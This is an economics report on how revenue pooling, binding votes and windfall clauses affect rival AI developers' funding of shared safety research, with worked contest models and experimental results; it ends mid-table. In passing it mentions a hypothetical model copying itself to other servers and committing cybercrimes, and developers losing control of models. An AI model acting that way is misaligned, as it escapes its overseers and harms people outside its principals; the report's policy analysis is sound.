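# How revenue-sharing and voting rules affect joint funding of shared safety research among AI developers

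## What shared AI safety research is and why rivals might not pay for it

Shared safety research is work that lowers the risk from every developer's AI systems, whoever pays for it. It may be a research finding, a test, a technical standard or a piece of software. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, sell to many of the same customers and face common dangers. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network, or its developer might lose control of it. A company that pays for research on those dangers bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to its competitors and the public. Rules for dividing the returns from competition among these companies, and rules for voting on what everyone contributes, can change how much they are willing to pay.

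### A test that every developer can use

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions that compares an AI model's knowledge of virology with that of human experts. A model that scores high may need safeguards before release. Epoch AI, a research group, counts the test among the three public ones that appear most often in the biological-risk sections of model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models. Tests like this also make it easy to compare companies, so the test becomes more useful as more developers run it.

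In *2025 in Review* (2026), Mueller and Donoughe of SecureBio list the organisation's sources of funding: a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, grants from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), government work in the United States and the European Union, and licences sold to several developers. They also report that all five developers named above cite SecureBio's tests in their model cards or risk frameworks. One of the five, xAI, is not on the list of Forum members in Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), which names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI may have bought a licence, but it could cite the public test without paying anyone.

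Anthropic and the UK government have funded other shared tools. Anthropic built Petri, a program that automatically probes models for harmful behaviour, and later handed its development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) is free for anyone to download, including rivals, and the UK government's AI Security Institute has used Petri in its research. British taxpayers paid for the institute's own testing framework, Inspect, on which the independent evaluator METR has built its platform.

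How much all this improves safety is uncertain. Mueller and Donoughe call it an open question how a model's test scores translate into real-world risk. A company will therefore find it hard to justify the spending, because nobody can measure the benefit and its competitors will share it.

### Why voluntary payments fall short

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less of it for others and it is hard to exclude people who don't pay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) distinguishes public goods from three other kinds. A private good, such as oil, meets neither condition. A common good, such as fish in the ocean, is open to all but is depleted by use. A club good, such as a satellite network, can serve many users at once, but its owner can exclude people. A published safety test is close to a pure public good because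 one developer can run it repeatedly without using it up for others.

Free riding means benefiting from a public good while leaving others to pay for it. It follows from spillovers, which are benefits that reach someone other than the payer. Suppose that several similar developers would each gain equally from another year of work on a test. If each considers only its own gain, and that gain is less than the cost, none of them pays, even if their combined gains would cover the cost several times over. If one of them does pay, the others have less reason to. This can happen even when no developer is reckless or misjudges the danger. Public goods get too little money when each party decides alone how much to give, a general result that Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020), in *Funding Public Projects*, trace to Paul Samuelson's work of 1954 and a 1986 paper by Bergstrom and colleagues.

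AI developers may spend too little on shared safety research and still fund some of it. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", one or more actors that gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. They apply the idea to powerful states, but it could also fit a large AI developer, and Anthropic's spending on Petri is consistent with that.

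A developer's stake is the amount it expects to keep, after the costs of racing, if no catastrophe happens. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a catastrophe that starts at any one company destroys every company's stake. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two profit-seeking firms similarly both lose all future profits if disaster strikes. A developer with a large stake therefore has a selfish reason to make its competitors' systems safer. But it has no selfish reason to consider its competitors' losses, so if the companies are equal, each one weighs only its own fraction of the industry's loss.

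The industry optimum is the size of fund that developers would choose if they decided together to maximise their joint profit. The social optimum also takes into account harm to people outside the industry. Gan makes a similar distinction about development speed, where the pace that is best for the companies jointly leaves out consumers' gains and any losses beyond the companies' own stakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example of such an outside loss. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim bears costs that the system's developer does not. Developers acting together would have no more reason to count that harm than a single company has, so cooperation can end free riding among them and still leave the fund smaller than the social optimum.

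### Safety that customers buy and safety that leaks to rivals

Some safety work pays for itself. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do, which benefits every firm, and negotiates a fee with each one. Each firm then adds its own safety training, which benefits only that firm, and competes for customers.

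Tsoy finds that the competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Fewer accidents mean lower costs, and a firm with lower costs sells more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. The firm counts those captured sales as a gain, although for the industry they largely cancel out. In Tsoy's formulas, the gain to one firm from cutting its costs, divided by the gain to the industry, is

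(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ),

where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily one firm's product replaces another's. With three firms and γ at one half, a firm values the improvement at about 1.7 times its worth to the industry. Even so, the firms in this example invest less than they would if customers' gains from cheaper goods counted too. An investment level above the industry optimum is therefore no sign that society is getting too much safety.

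The provider's position is different, because its work benefits all the firms and it recovers only part of that benefit through fees. Suppose that a flat subscription fee splits the gain from the model equally, and that the provider's general-purpose safety data carries over to the firms' tasks with strongly diminishing returns (an exponent of one half). Under Tsoy's formulas, as long as the firms still do some training themselves, the provider's safety data is then a quarter of the amount that would maximise joint profit. The firms would all be better off if they paid the provider to do more, but separate fee negotiations don't lead to that payment. So a provider whose spending helps many firms can underinvest in safety even when customers care about it.

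Tsoy deals only with smaller, frequent errors that shrink with more training data and leaves out catastrophic risk. The main measure of welfare also omits direct harm to consumers from accidents. In an extension that includes this harm, the best level of investment is not always higher, because safer systems lower costs and raise output, which can lead to more accidents.

The market incentive to prevent rare disasters looks much weaker. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. Chatbots that state falsehoods as fact annoy customers every day, and a developer that fixed the problem would win business. A model that copied itself to other servers during testing and committed cybercrimes would mostly hurt people who are not its developer's customers. Preventing such an event brings in few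 sales, partly because customers can hardly tell whether one developer has made it less likely than another has.

Trout adds that a developer must pay for exploratory safety research before it sells anything that uses the results, and that the cost is about the same whether it then serves a tenth of the market or half. The more companies divide the market, the fewer sales each has to cover that cost. The research also produces mostly ideas, which economists find spill over to other firms more readily than machines or buildings do. The developer that funds the research therefore bears the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. Trout expects this to hurt new lines of research, such as ways to control AI systems that nobody can fully trust, more than small improvements to established methods. Developers have already spent heavily on refining one such method, training models on people's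 ratings of their answers.

The reasoning is plausible, but there is little direct evidence about AI developers. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority, but their opinions are weak evidence of what any company spends. Studies of other industries have produced conflicting results on whether fiercer competition reduces spending on pollution control. Trout also favours compulsory insurance as a remedy and works for a company that insures AI risks, although the company did not fund the paper.

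### Publishing, withholding and licensing

A developer can choose how public to make its safety research. Publishing it in full, as Anthropic did with Petri, gives the widest protection but earns nothing directly. Keeping it secret lets the developer offer a safer product than its rivals and recover more of the research's cost. But the rivals then lack the method, and an accident at one of them can still wipe out the developer's stake.

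Organizations can have good reasons to withhold some safety work. SecureBio keeps several of its tests private, and a test loses its value if the answers end up in a model's training data. A harder problem, which Blomquist and colleagues point out, is that some safety research also makes AI systems more capable, so sharing it can spread the abilities that people worry about.

Licensing sits between these. It makes the test a club good, available only to those who pay, and gives the seller an income. Mueller and Donoughe describe SecureBio's licences as part of a more durable way to fund its work. But everyone, including companies that don't buy a licence, still benefits from the lower risk when other companies use the test. The companies that pay also remain exposed to risk from any company that doesn't, and the company least willing to pay may well have the systems that most need checking.

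Sharing research that makes AI more powerful works through a different mechanism. Gan considers an ideal case in which every company publishes its capability findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, and each company's research advances all the others, so each bears the full danger that its own research adds. The companies therefore slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Gan acknowledges that real publication is late and incomplete, and that it reaches foreign competitors. In Tsoy's model, by contrast, firms that build on a freely available AI model generally end up with less total safety investment, because no provider invests on behalf of all of them.

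### Dividing the returns and voting on the payments

AI developers can divide the returns from their competition in several ways. Under a winner-take-all rule, the developer that comes first gets the whole prize. Under proportional division, each developer's share matches its performance. Under revenue sharing, developers agree to pool part of their returns and split the pool by a rule fixed in advance. Pooling affects incentives much as it does among waiters. Waiters who keep their own tips have little reason to help at a colleague's table. If they pool tips, help at any table raises everyone's share, but each waiter keeps less of what their own effort brings in. Each way of dividing returns changes a developer's stake and also what it gains by moving money from safety to speed.

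Gan's model gives some idea of how much the prize can matter. In an illustrative case with three companies and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, racing companies run a far higher risk than companies under a common speed limit. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of that gap if it is the first change, and 65% on average across the two possible orders of the changes. These figures depend heavily on assumed inputs. Gan also holds safety effort fixed, so the figures concern how fast companies race and do not show that sharing the prize would lead anyone to fund more safety research.

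Voting changes how payments are set. Brandl and colleagues mention the residents of an apartment complex who want to coordinate spending on the courtyard garden or on cleaning. If each resident gives what they like, some will give nothing and enjoy the garden anyway. If the residents instead vote on a charge that binds everyone, a resident who votes for a higher charge is also voting to raise the neighbours' payments, which makes a yes vote much more attractive than donating alone. The outcome then depends on the voting rule: who can vote, whether owners of larger flats get more votes, and how large a majority is needed. Residents who never use the garden can block the charge if it needs a large majority, but they may have to pay it if a small majority is enough.

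Both approaches require rival AI developers to discuss money, which raises questions under antitrust law, the law against agreements that restrict competition. Felstead argues that the possibility of antitrust action may deter companies from joint safety work, even where their worries have little legal basis.

Economists have also studied elections in which candidates compete by promising to spend on public goods. Their results do not automatically apply to companies, which seek profit rather than office. A developer that comes second in the market can still earn a great deal, and it would lose that income in a catastrophe, whereas a candidate who cares only about office benefits from a public good only to the extent that it wins votes. Developers voting on a common fund would also be deciding how much they themselves pay, while citizens in an election choose someone else to decide for them.

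## A worked example with three developers and one fund

Revenue sharing and voting can both lead developers to pay more for shared safety research, but for different reasons. This section illustrates the difference with a small numerical model, made for this report from standard parts of economic theory. The numbers are arbitrary because nobody has measured the real values for AI developers. Only the direction of each result and the reason behind it might carry over to the real industry.

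### How much one payer puts into the fund

Three developers together earn an industry profit of V = 300 if no catastrophe happens, before they pay for racing or research. If a catastrophe happens, they earn nothing. The unit of money could be $100 million or anything else. The developers can pay into a common fund for shared safety research. If the fund holds F, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is

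p(F) = 1 − 0.2·exp(−F/10).

With an empty fund, the risk of catastrophe is 20%. The first unit of money lowers that risk by 1.9 percentage points. Each further unit lowers it by less than the one before, and the twenty-first lowers it by less than 0.3 points.

Suppose that one developer has a stake of R to lose in a catastrophe. Another unit of research costs it 1 and gains it R times the rise in the survival chance. It stops paying when the gain has fallen to the cost, which is where R·p′(F) = 1. Solving for F gives

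F = 10·ln(0.02R),

or zero if that number is negative. A developer with a stake of 50 or less therefore pays nothing, although it faces a one-in-five chance of losing everything. With a stake of 100 it pays 6.9, which brings the risk down to 10%. With a stake of 200 it pays 13.9, and the risk falls to 5%. As long as the payer gives anything at all, the remaining risk is 10 divided by the stake, so doubling the stake halves the risk.

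### What racing costs

Once the fund is in place, the developers race for customers. Economists often describe such races as a Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock. Each developer i spends x_i on racing, and its share of the prize is

x_i^m / (x_1^m + x_2^m + x_3^m).

The exponent m is decisiveness. A developer that spends twice as much as a single rival gets two thirds of the prize if m is 1, and eight ninths if m is 3. If m is 0, spending makes no difference to its share.

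Under revenue sharing, the developers pool a fraction t of all revenue and split it equally, so they race only for the rest. With n equal developers, each one ends up with a share of 1/n. If one of them spends 1% more on racing, its share rises by m(n−1)/n² of a percentage point, and it keeps a fraction 1 − t of the extra revenue. Each developer increases its spending until this gain no longer covers the cost, which happens at (1−t)·m·V·(n−1)/n². Subtracting that from an equal share of industry profit gives the stake:

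R = (V/n)·[1 − (1−t)·m·(n−1)/n].

With three developers, no pooling and a decisiveness of 1, each developer spends 66.7 on racing and keeps 33.3. Together they spend 200 to divide 300. From their point of view the money is wasted, because each would still have a third of the market if all three halved their spending, but none of them can cut alone without losing customers.

*The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, gives the same formula for a race without pooling. Total spending rises with the number of contestants, so five equal developers would spend 240 of the 300 and keep 12 each, far too little for any of them to pay into the fund.

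According to *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests*, the formula describes a stable outcome only if m is no higher than n/(n−1), which is 1.5 for three developers. If m is higher, every developer would make a loss by following the formula and would do better to stay out of the race.

### Pooling revenue, voting, or both

If payments are voluntary, each developer considers only its own stake. Three equal developers will together pay the same amount that one would pay alone, and the formula does not determine how they divide it.

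Under a binding vote on equal payments, each developer pays only one third of the cost of a unit of research, because the other two pay the rest. Each therefore votes for the fund that a single payer with three times its stake would choose. Equal developers all want the same amount, so any voting rule leads to the same fund. This fund is also the industry optimum for the given degree of pooling.

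With a decisiveness of 1, the results are as follows.

| Share of revenue pooled | Stake of each developer | Fund with voluntary payments | Remaining risk | Fund with a binding vote | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 0 | 20% | 6.9 | 10% |
| Half | 66.7 | 2.9 | 15% | 13.9 | 5% |
| All | 100 | 6.9 | 10% | 17.9 | 3.3% |

Sharing revenue saves money that the developers would otherwise waste on racing, so each has more to protect. But it does not stop free riding, because even with all revenue pooled, each developer ignores the other two when it decides how much to pay. A binding vote removes free riding but does not stop the developers from wasting money on the race. The fund is largest when they use both rules.

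Pooling alone and voting alone both produce a fund of 6.9 here only because decisiveness, m, is set to 1. In a gentler race, with m at 0.5, voting alone would raise the fund to 13.9, while full pooling alone would still give 6.9. Developers have less reason to protect profits that they expect to spend on racing each other, so voting raises less in a fiercer race. Once m reaches 1.25, the three developers' stakes add up to no more than 50, and they would vote for a fund of zero.

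The two rules also differ in how much profit they bring. Without either of them, each developer can expect 26.7, which is its stake multiplied by an 80% chance of survival. A vote alone raises this only to 27.7, even though it halves the risk. Full pooling alone raises it to an average of 87.7, and both together to 90.7. Nearly all of the developers' gain from pooling is therefore money saved on racing, and they might want to pool revenue even if they cared little about safety. (Gan's model of an AI race also lets speed itself raise the danger. The example leaves this out, and it would be a further reason to slow the race.)

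### Whole prizes, shared prizes and all-pay races

In the model, a lottery for the whole market and a proportional split of it lead to the same spending, the same stake and the same fund, provided that the developers are equal, decisiveness is the same under both rules, and the developers are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average profit. A risk-neutral developer values a one-in-three chance of winning 300 the same as a certain 100, and extra spending raises the chance of winning by as much as it would raise a share.

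Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that economists can read Tullock's formula as either a chance of victory or a share of the prize. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2018), in *Rent-seeking incentives in share contests*, explain that the two readings lead to the same behaviour if each extra dollar of prize money is worth the same to a contestant however much it already has, and if the cost of effort is subtracted.

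Winner-take-all markets do much more damage when the developer that spends the most is certain to win. Economists call this an all-pay auction because the losers also pay what they bid. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) proved in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that equal contestants each expect to gain nothing, and that their combined spending equals the whole prize on average. Each developer's stake in the example would then be zero, as would the three stakes combined, so a binding vote would not help.

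Pooling would still work in an all-pay race, because the developers can use up only the revenue they compete for. If they pooled half, each would still be guaranteed 50. That is slightly too little for anyone to pay voluntarily, but a binding vote would produce a fund of 11.0. If they pooled everything, the results would match the bottom row of the table above.

Laboratory experiments support the idea that more decisive contests waste more. In an early experiment by Millner and Pratt, pairs of people competed for an $8 prize. They spent 56% of the prize on average when decisiveness was 1, close to the predicted 50%, and 84% when it was 3. The standard formula gives 150% for a decisiveness of 3, but *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) showed that the formula does not apply to a contest this decisive, and that rational players would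 not spend more than the prize on average.

In *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020) compared the prize rules. They recruited 144 undergraduates at Purdue University for 12 sessions. In each round, the computer paired students at random, and both chose an effort between 0 and 100 to compete for a prize worth 100. An effort of e cost e²/100, so the maximum effort cost as much as the prize. The computer then multiplied each student's effort by a random number to represent luck. This number lay between 0.5 and 1.5 in half of the sessions and between 0 and 2 in the other half.

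Every student played 20 rounds under each of three rules. Under one, the better performer took the whole prize. Under another, the computer drew the winner by lottery, with better odds for the better performer. Under the last, the two students divided the prize in proportion to performance.

| Prize rule | Luck | Predicted effort | Actual effort | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
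| Best performer wins | Low | 70.7 | 62.4 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Best performer wins | High | 50.0 | 51.2 | 25.0 | 20.8 |
| Lottery | Low | 34.6 | 51.3 | 38.0 | 19.7 |
| Lottery | High | 31.1 | 46.1 | 40.3 | 25.8 |
| Proportional split | Low | 34.6 | 45.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| Proportional split | High | 31.1 | 42.4 | 40.3 | 28.9 |

The gain in the last column is the experiment's equivalent of a developer's stake, and it was highest under the proportional split. The students tried harder in the lottery than under the split, although the theory predicts no difference. One reason may be that people like to win. When Cason and colleagues offered a prize of zero, nearly 60% of the students still paid something for the chance to be declared the winner. If the people who run AI companies feel the same way, dividing the prize would protect their stakes somewhat better than the model implies.

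When luck played a larger part, students competing under the rule that the best performer wins spent less and kept about three times as much. An AI race in which nobody can be sure that more spending will bring a breakthrough might therefore waste less than a pure all-pay race.

The experiment used pairs of students playing for small sums, with no catastrophe and no common fund, so it tests only the racing half of the model. It also fixed the number of competitors. An earlier experiment, *Entry into winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010), let people decide whether to compete and found that proportional prizes attracted more competitors. More competitors would mean a smaller stake for each, which could offset some of the benefit of a gentler rule.

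### Developers of different sizes

Real developers are not equal, so suppose now that three developers have fixed shares of 60%, 30% and 10% of the revenue and no longer race. Their stakes are 180, 90 and 30.

With voluntary payments, the largest developer funds 12.8 by itself. The middle one would pay 5.9 if nobody else paid, but it adds nothing because the largest already pays more than that. The smallest would never pay anything. This is an example of Olson's privileged group. The risk falls to 5.6%, lower than three equal developers achieve with voluntary payments, even when they pool everything.

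If the developers set up a common fund instead, the amount that each prefers depends on how they divide the bill.

| Developer | Stake | Fund it would pay for alone | Preferred fund with equal payments | Preferred fund with a levy proportional to revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest (60%) | 180 | 12.8 | 23.8 | 17.9 |
| Middle (30%) | 90 | 5.9 | 16.9 | 17.9 |
| Smallest (10%) | 30 | 0 | 5.9 | 17.9 |

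With equal payments, the voting rule determines the size of the fund. If each developer has one vote and the majority decides, the fund will be 16.9, the amount the middle developer wants. The smallest developer would join it in voting against a larger fund, and the largest would join it in voting against a smaller one. If every increase needs unanimous consent, the fund stops growing at 5.9, the amount the smallest developer wants. If votes are weighted by revenue, the largest developer has 60% of them and can impose its preferred amount, 23.8.

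A simple majority comes close to the industry optimum of 17.9, but only because of how the shares happen to be split in this example. If the shares were 80%, 10% and 10%, the two small developers would form the majority and stop the fund at 5.9.

A levy proportional to revenue removes the disagreement. The largest developer gets 60% of the benefit of a safer industry and pays 60% of the cost, and the smallest gets 10% and pays 10%. Because each developer's share of the cost matches its share of the benefit, all three want a fund of 17.9 and the voting rule no longer matters. This depends on revenue being a good measure of what each developer would lose in a catastrophe. A young company with little revenue but high expected profits would have a larger share of the benefit than of the cost, so it would vote for a bigger fund.

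Developers that agree on the size of a levy may still disagree on whether to have one, depending largely on what would happen if the vote failed. If nobody would then pay anything, the three developers could expect profits of 144, 72 and 24. With the levy they would get 163.2, 81.6 and 27.2, so all of them would vote for it. But if the largest developer would go on paying 12.8 alone, the other two could expect 85.0 and 28.3 without paying anything. They would then vote the levy down by two to one, although it would slightly increase total profit. The levy would pass if votes were weighted by revenue.

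*Mechanism Design by a Politician* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) analyses a general version of this problem. One member of a group proposes a public good and a list of individual payments, and the plan binds everyone if enough members vote for it. The proposer doesn't know how much the others value the public good. Valvassori Bolgè finds that the fallback affects both the size of the public good and the coalition that supports it. If the plan can pass without the votes of enough members, a better fallback can make the public good larger or smaller.

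The outcome also depends on who makes the proposal. Suppose all three developers pay the same amount, the vote must be unanimous, and nobody pays if it fails. A proposer who can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer could get the smallest developer to accept a fund of about 13.2, more than twice the amount it wants, because that is still slightly better for it than no fund.

Letting a majority decide who pays is also risky. In one version of Valvassori Bolgè's model, the proposer offers acceptable terms to just enough voters to win and charges everyone else the maximum. Two AI developers could do the same to a third. The developers can prevent this by fixing a payment formula, such as a percentage of revenue, before any vote.

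### Why a vote must bind those who stay out

The three equal developers that pool all their revenue have voted for a fund of 17.9. Each pays 6.0 and can expect a profit of 90.7. If one of them could stop paying into the fund while still receiving its third of the pooled revenue, the other two would count only their own stakes and reduce the fund to 13.9. The risk would rise from 3.3% to 5%, but the developer that stopped paying could expect a profit of 95.0.

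A developer therefore gains by leaving, and so would the next one. The two that remain can expect 88.1 each. If one of them also leaves, it gets 90.0, and the last developer funds 6.9 alone. Even the two free riders then have less than the 90.7 they started with.

A developer that foresaw this sequence might decide to stay. The developers could also agree that the fund will exist only if all three join. But if one left, the other two would still do slightly better by keeping a smaller fund and splitting its bill equally than by going back to voluntary payments. A developer considering leaving might therefore reasonably doubt that the others would dissolve the fund. Requiring all three to join also lets any developer hold out for better terms.

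The temptation is stronger if a developer can also take its revenue out of the pool. The remaining two would share their revenue, so each would keep only half of what it won, while the outsider would keep all of its own. With a decisiveness of 1, the outsider would spend 66.7 on racing and take two thirds of the market, raising its stake to 133.3. With that much to lose, it would pay 9.8 into a safety fund by itself and still expect a profit of 113.5. The other two would get 30.8 each.

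Valvassori Bolgè cites research going back to 1986 which found that, when members have private information and can refuse to take part, the provision of a public good collapses as the group grows. Majority rule avoids this by forcing the minority to pay. For a safety fund, the vote would have to bind developers that never agreed to join, which a voluntary association can't do without help from a government.

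### What happens when the assumptions change

The effect of revenue sharing depends on when the developers spend their racing money. If they have already spent it when they decide on the fund, it is gone whether or not a catastrophe follows. Each can still lose its full third of the revenue, or 100. The fund would then be 6.9 with voluntary payments and 17.9 with a binding vote, whether or not the developers pool revenue. AI developers have already paid for many of their data centres, so pooling could raise their stakes only by reducing what they spend from now on.

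Risk aversion gives developers a reason to prefer a shared prize. If a company values money by its square root, four times the profit is worth only twice as much to it. Before racing costs, a one-in-three chance of winning 300 would then be worth no more than a guaranteed 33.3, while a proportional share would be worth the full 100. In the experiment by Cason and colleagues, more than 60% of the students were risk-averse, and they tended to put in less effort. Companies with many diversified shareholders may care less about risk than students do. Dickson and colleagues add that if extra revenue loses value quickly enough, contestants may compete less hard for a bigger prize, contrary to the standard formula.

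Uncertainty about market shares can help the developers agree. If all three expect an average share of one third, they will all vote for 17.9, even with equal payments. After they learn that the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, their preferred funds range from 5.9 to 23.8. It should therefore be easier to settle the rules before anyone has a clear lead.

Overconfidence can lead developers to reject a revenue pool. Suppose each developer believes it will win 60% of the market. After racing costs of 66.7, it would expect to keep 113.3, so it would turn down a pool that offered it 100. All three could make this mistake, even though their shares can't add up to 180%. *Overconfidence in Tullock contests* (Sekeris, 2025) studies contestants who overestimate the effect of their own effort. Greater overconfidence can raise or lower their spending, depending on how strong it is relative to the number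 of contestants, but it always attracts more contestants. It can also push total spending above the value of the prize.

The Tullock formula may exaggerate waste. Under it, a developer that spends nothing loses everything to a rival that spends a single dollar, so a truce can never last. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the contestants' spending rather than the ratio. In one of his examples, two contestants for a prize of 100 both spend nothing and get 50 each. If an AI race worked like that, pooling would save nothing, and only the vote would add to the fund. But customers can easily switch between similar AI products, so a lasting truce seems unlikely without an agreement.

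Harm outside the industry matters more than any of these changes. Suppose a catastrophe would also cost the public 2,700, or nine times the industry's profit. With all revenue pooled, the total loss would be 3,000, and the social optimum would be a fund of 40.9, which would reduce the risk to about 0.3%. The best the developers manage for themselves is a fund of 17.9, which leaves the risk at 3.3%, ten times as high as at the social optimum. No voting rule closes this gap if only developers vote and each votes for its own profit.

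The example also treats all racing as waste. In reality, some of the money spent on racing pays for better products, and pooling would weaken the incentive to make them. *Putting Free-Riding to Work* (Heintzelman, Salant and Schott, 2008) studies this trade-off in fishing. It models partnerships whose members split revenue equally but pay their own costs. By 1988, 147 groups of Japanese fishermen were pooling their income. Skippers in the glass-shrimp fishery said they pooled mainly to avoid crowding the best fishing spots.

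Pooling makes fishermen work less for two reasons. A boat that catches more leaves fewer fish for its partners, and its owner shares their loss. The owner also gives away part of the extra catch while paying the whole cost of getting it. If fishermen would otherwise catch too much, some of this reduction in effort is useful. Heintzelman and colleagues show that total effort is too high if everyone works alone and too low if everyone joins a single pool. The best result comes from some number of competing pools in between.

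If three AI developers shared a single pool, none of them would pay for an improvement unless it brought in more than three times its cost. Skipping the other improvements would shrink the industry's profit, but with a decisiveness of 1, each developer's stake would still be higher than without pooling unless profit fell by more than two thirds, from 300 to below 100.

Customers, however, can lose from pooling, because it can restrict output. Heintzelman and colleagues give an example with 12 producers, each with costs of 3 per unit, in a market where the price is 19 minus total output. By their formula, if the producers work separately, they make about 14.8 units and sell them at about 4.2. If they form four revenue-sharing partnerships of three, they make 8 units and sell them at 11, exactly as a monopolist would. They need no secret deal on prices, because no partner has a reason to produce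 more. But something must keep members from leaving to work alone, and in this example the partnerships hold only if a producer working alone is at most 39% as productive as one in a team.

Heintzelman and colleagues warn antitrust authorities about such partnerships, and the warning would apply to AI developers that pooled most of their revenue in the name of safety. A levy threatens competition much less. In the three-developer example, a fund of 17.9 takes 6% of the industry's revenue of 300, so a developer that wins more customers still keeps 94% of the added revenue.

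## The windfall clause and other ways to share the winner's profits

Under a windfall clause, a developer promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever grow extraordinarily large. Unlike a revenue pool, which takes money from its members every year, the clause takes almost nothing unless that happens. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed it in *The Windfall Clause* (2020) as a way to spread the benefits of AI. The argument that the clause could also make a race between developers safer came a year later. That argument depends heavily on how much the developers pledge and who receives the money.

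### The pledge and its payment bands

O'Keefe said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that a windfall starts when a firm's annual profits exceed 1% of gross world product, the combined output of all countries. That is more than $1 trillion, several times the largest annual profit any company has ever made.

The clause would work like an income tax with bands. O’Keefe and colleagues give an example of a schedule:

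| Annual profit, as a share of gross world product | Part of the profit in this band that the developer gives away |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If the world produced $100 trillion in a year and one developer made a profit of $2 trillion, the developer would give away $9 billion from the second band and $200 billion from the third, or about 10% of its profit in total. A developer that doesn't expect profits on that scale would give up very little by signing. Even so, no leading developer appears to have signed a windfall clause.

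OpenAI adopted a related rule in 2019, when it set up a for-profit company and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025, when it turned the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and gave investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about 26% of the shares and a right to more if their price rises far enough. It now gains from growth at any level, but the old rule would have given it nearly everything above the cap if profits became enormous.

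The cap on investors' returns applied only to OpenAI, so its competitors had as much to gain from winning as before. OpenAI later removed the cap, which shows that a company can undo a limit it has placed on itself.

### A race in which safety costs speed

The safety argument for a windfall clause starts from a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

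A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A developer that would earn nothing after losing a winner-take-all market has an enmity of about 1, even if it doesn't hate its rival.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's skill and that the best team is ahead of the next by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the second team to overtake it. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and s − Δ is then also its expected payoff. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. It accepts defeat as long as that is at least as much, so the leader can afford a safety level of up to

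s = Δ / e,

or full safety if Δ is larger than e.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.8. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which is better for it than the 0.1 it would get by losing. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.25. The chance of a disaster is then 75%, although both teams would have been better off in a safer race.

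Adding teams raises the risk of disaster, because the top two are then likely to be closer in skill. Knowing more about each team's skill can also raise the risk. Suppose there are two teams, skill ranges from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1. If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. If both know everyone's skill, the average chance rises to 67%.

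Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the original model makes the extreme assumption that the slightest advantage in score guarantees victory, which means decisiveness is infinite. When luck plays a larger part, teams cut fewer corners, and public knowledge of everyone's skill is often safer than secrecy.

### What the pledge changes

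Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a pledge to this race. The winner gives a share τ of its prize to good causes. A further number, d, measures how much less a team values donated money than money it keeps. At d = 0, a donated dollar is worth as much to the team as a dollar of its own. At d = 1, it is worth nothing. If the winner's AI works, the payoffs are

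winner: 1 − τd

loser: (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d).

The gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs is (1 − τ)e, so pledging half of the prize halves it. The donation doesn't affect the gap because the winner and loser value it equally.

A team tempted to cut safety compares that gap with the payoff it would put at risk by winning unsafely. Dividing the gap by the winner's payoff gives an effective enmity of

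e(1 − τ) / (1 − τd),

which replaces e in the formula for the leader's safety. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, as before, the results are as follows.

| Share of prize pledged | Worth of a donated dollar to the teams | Winner's payoff if the AI works | Loser's payoff if the AI works | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
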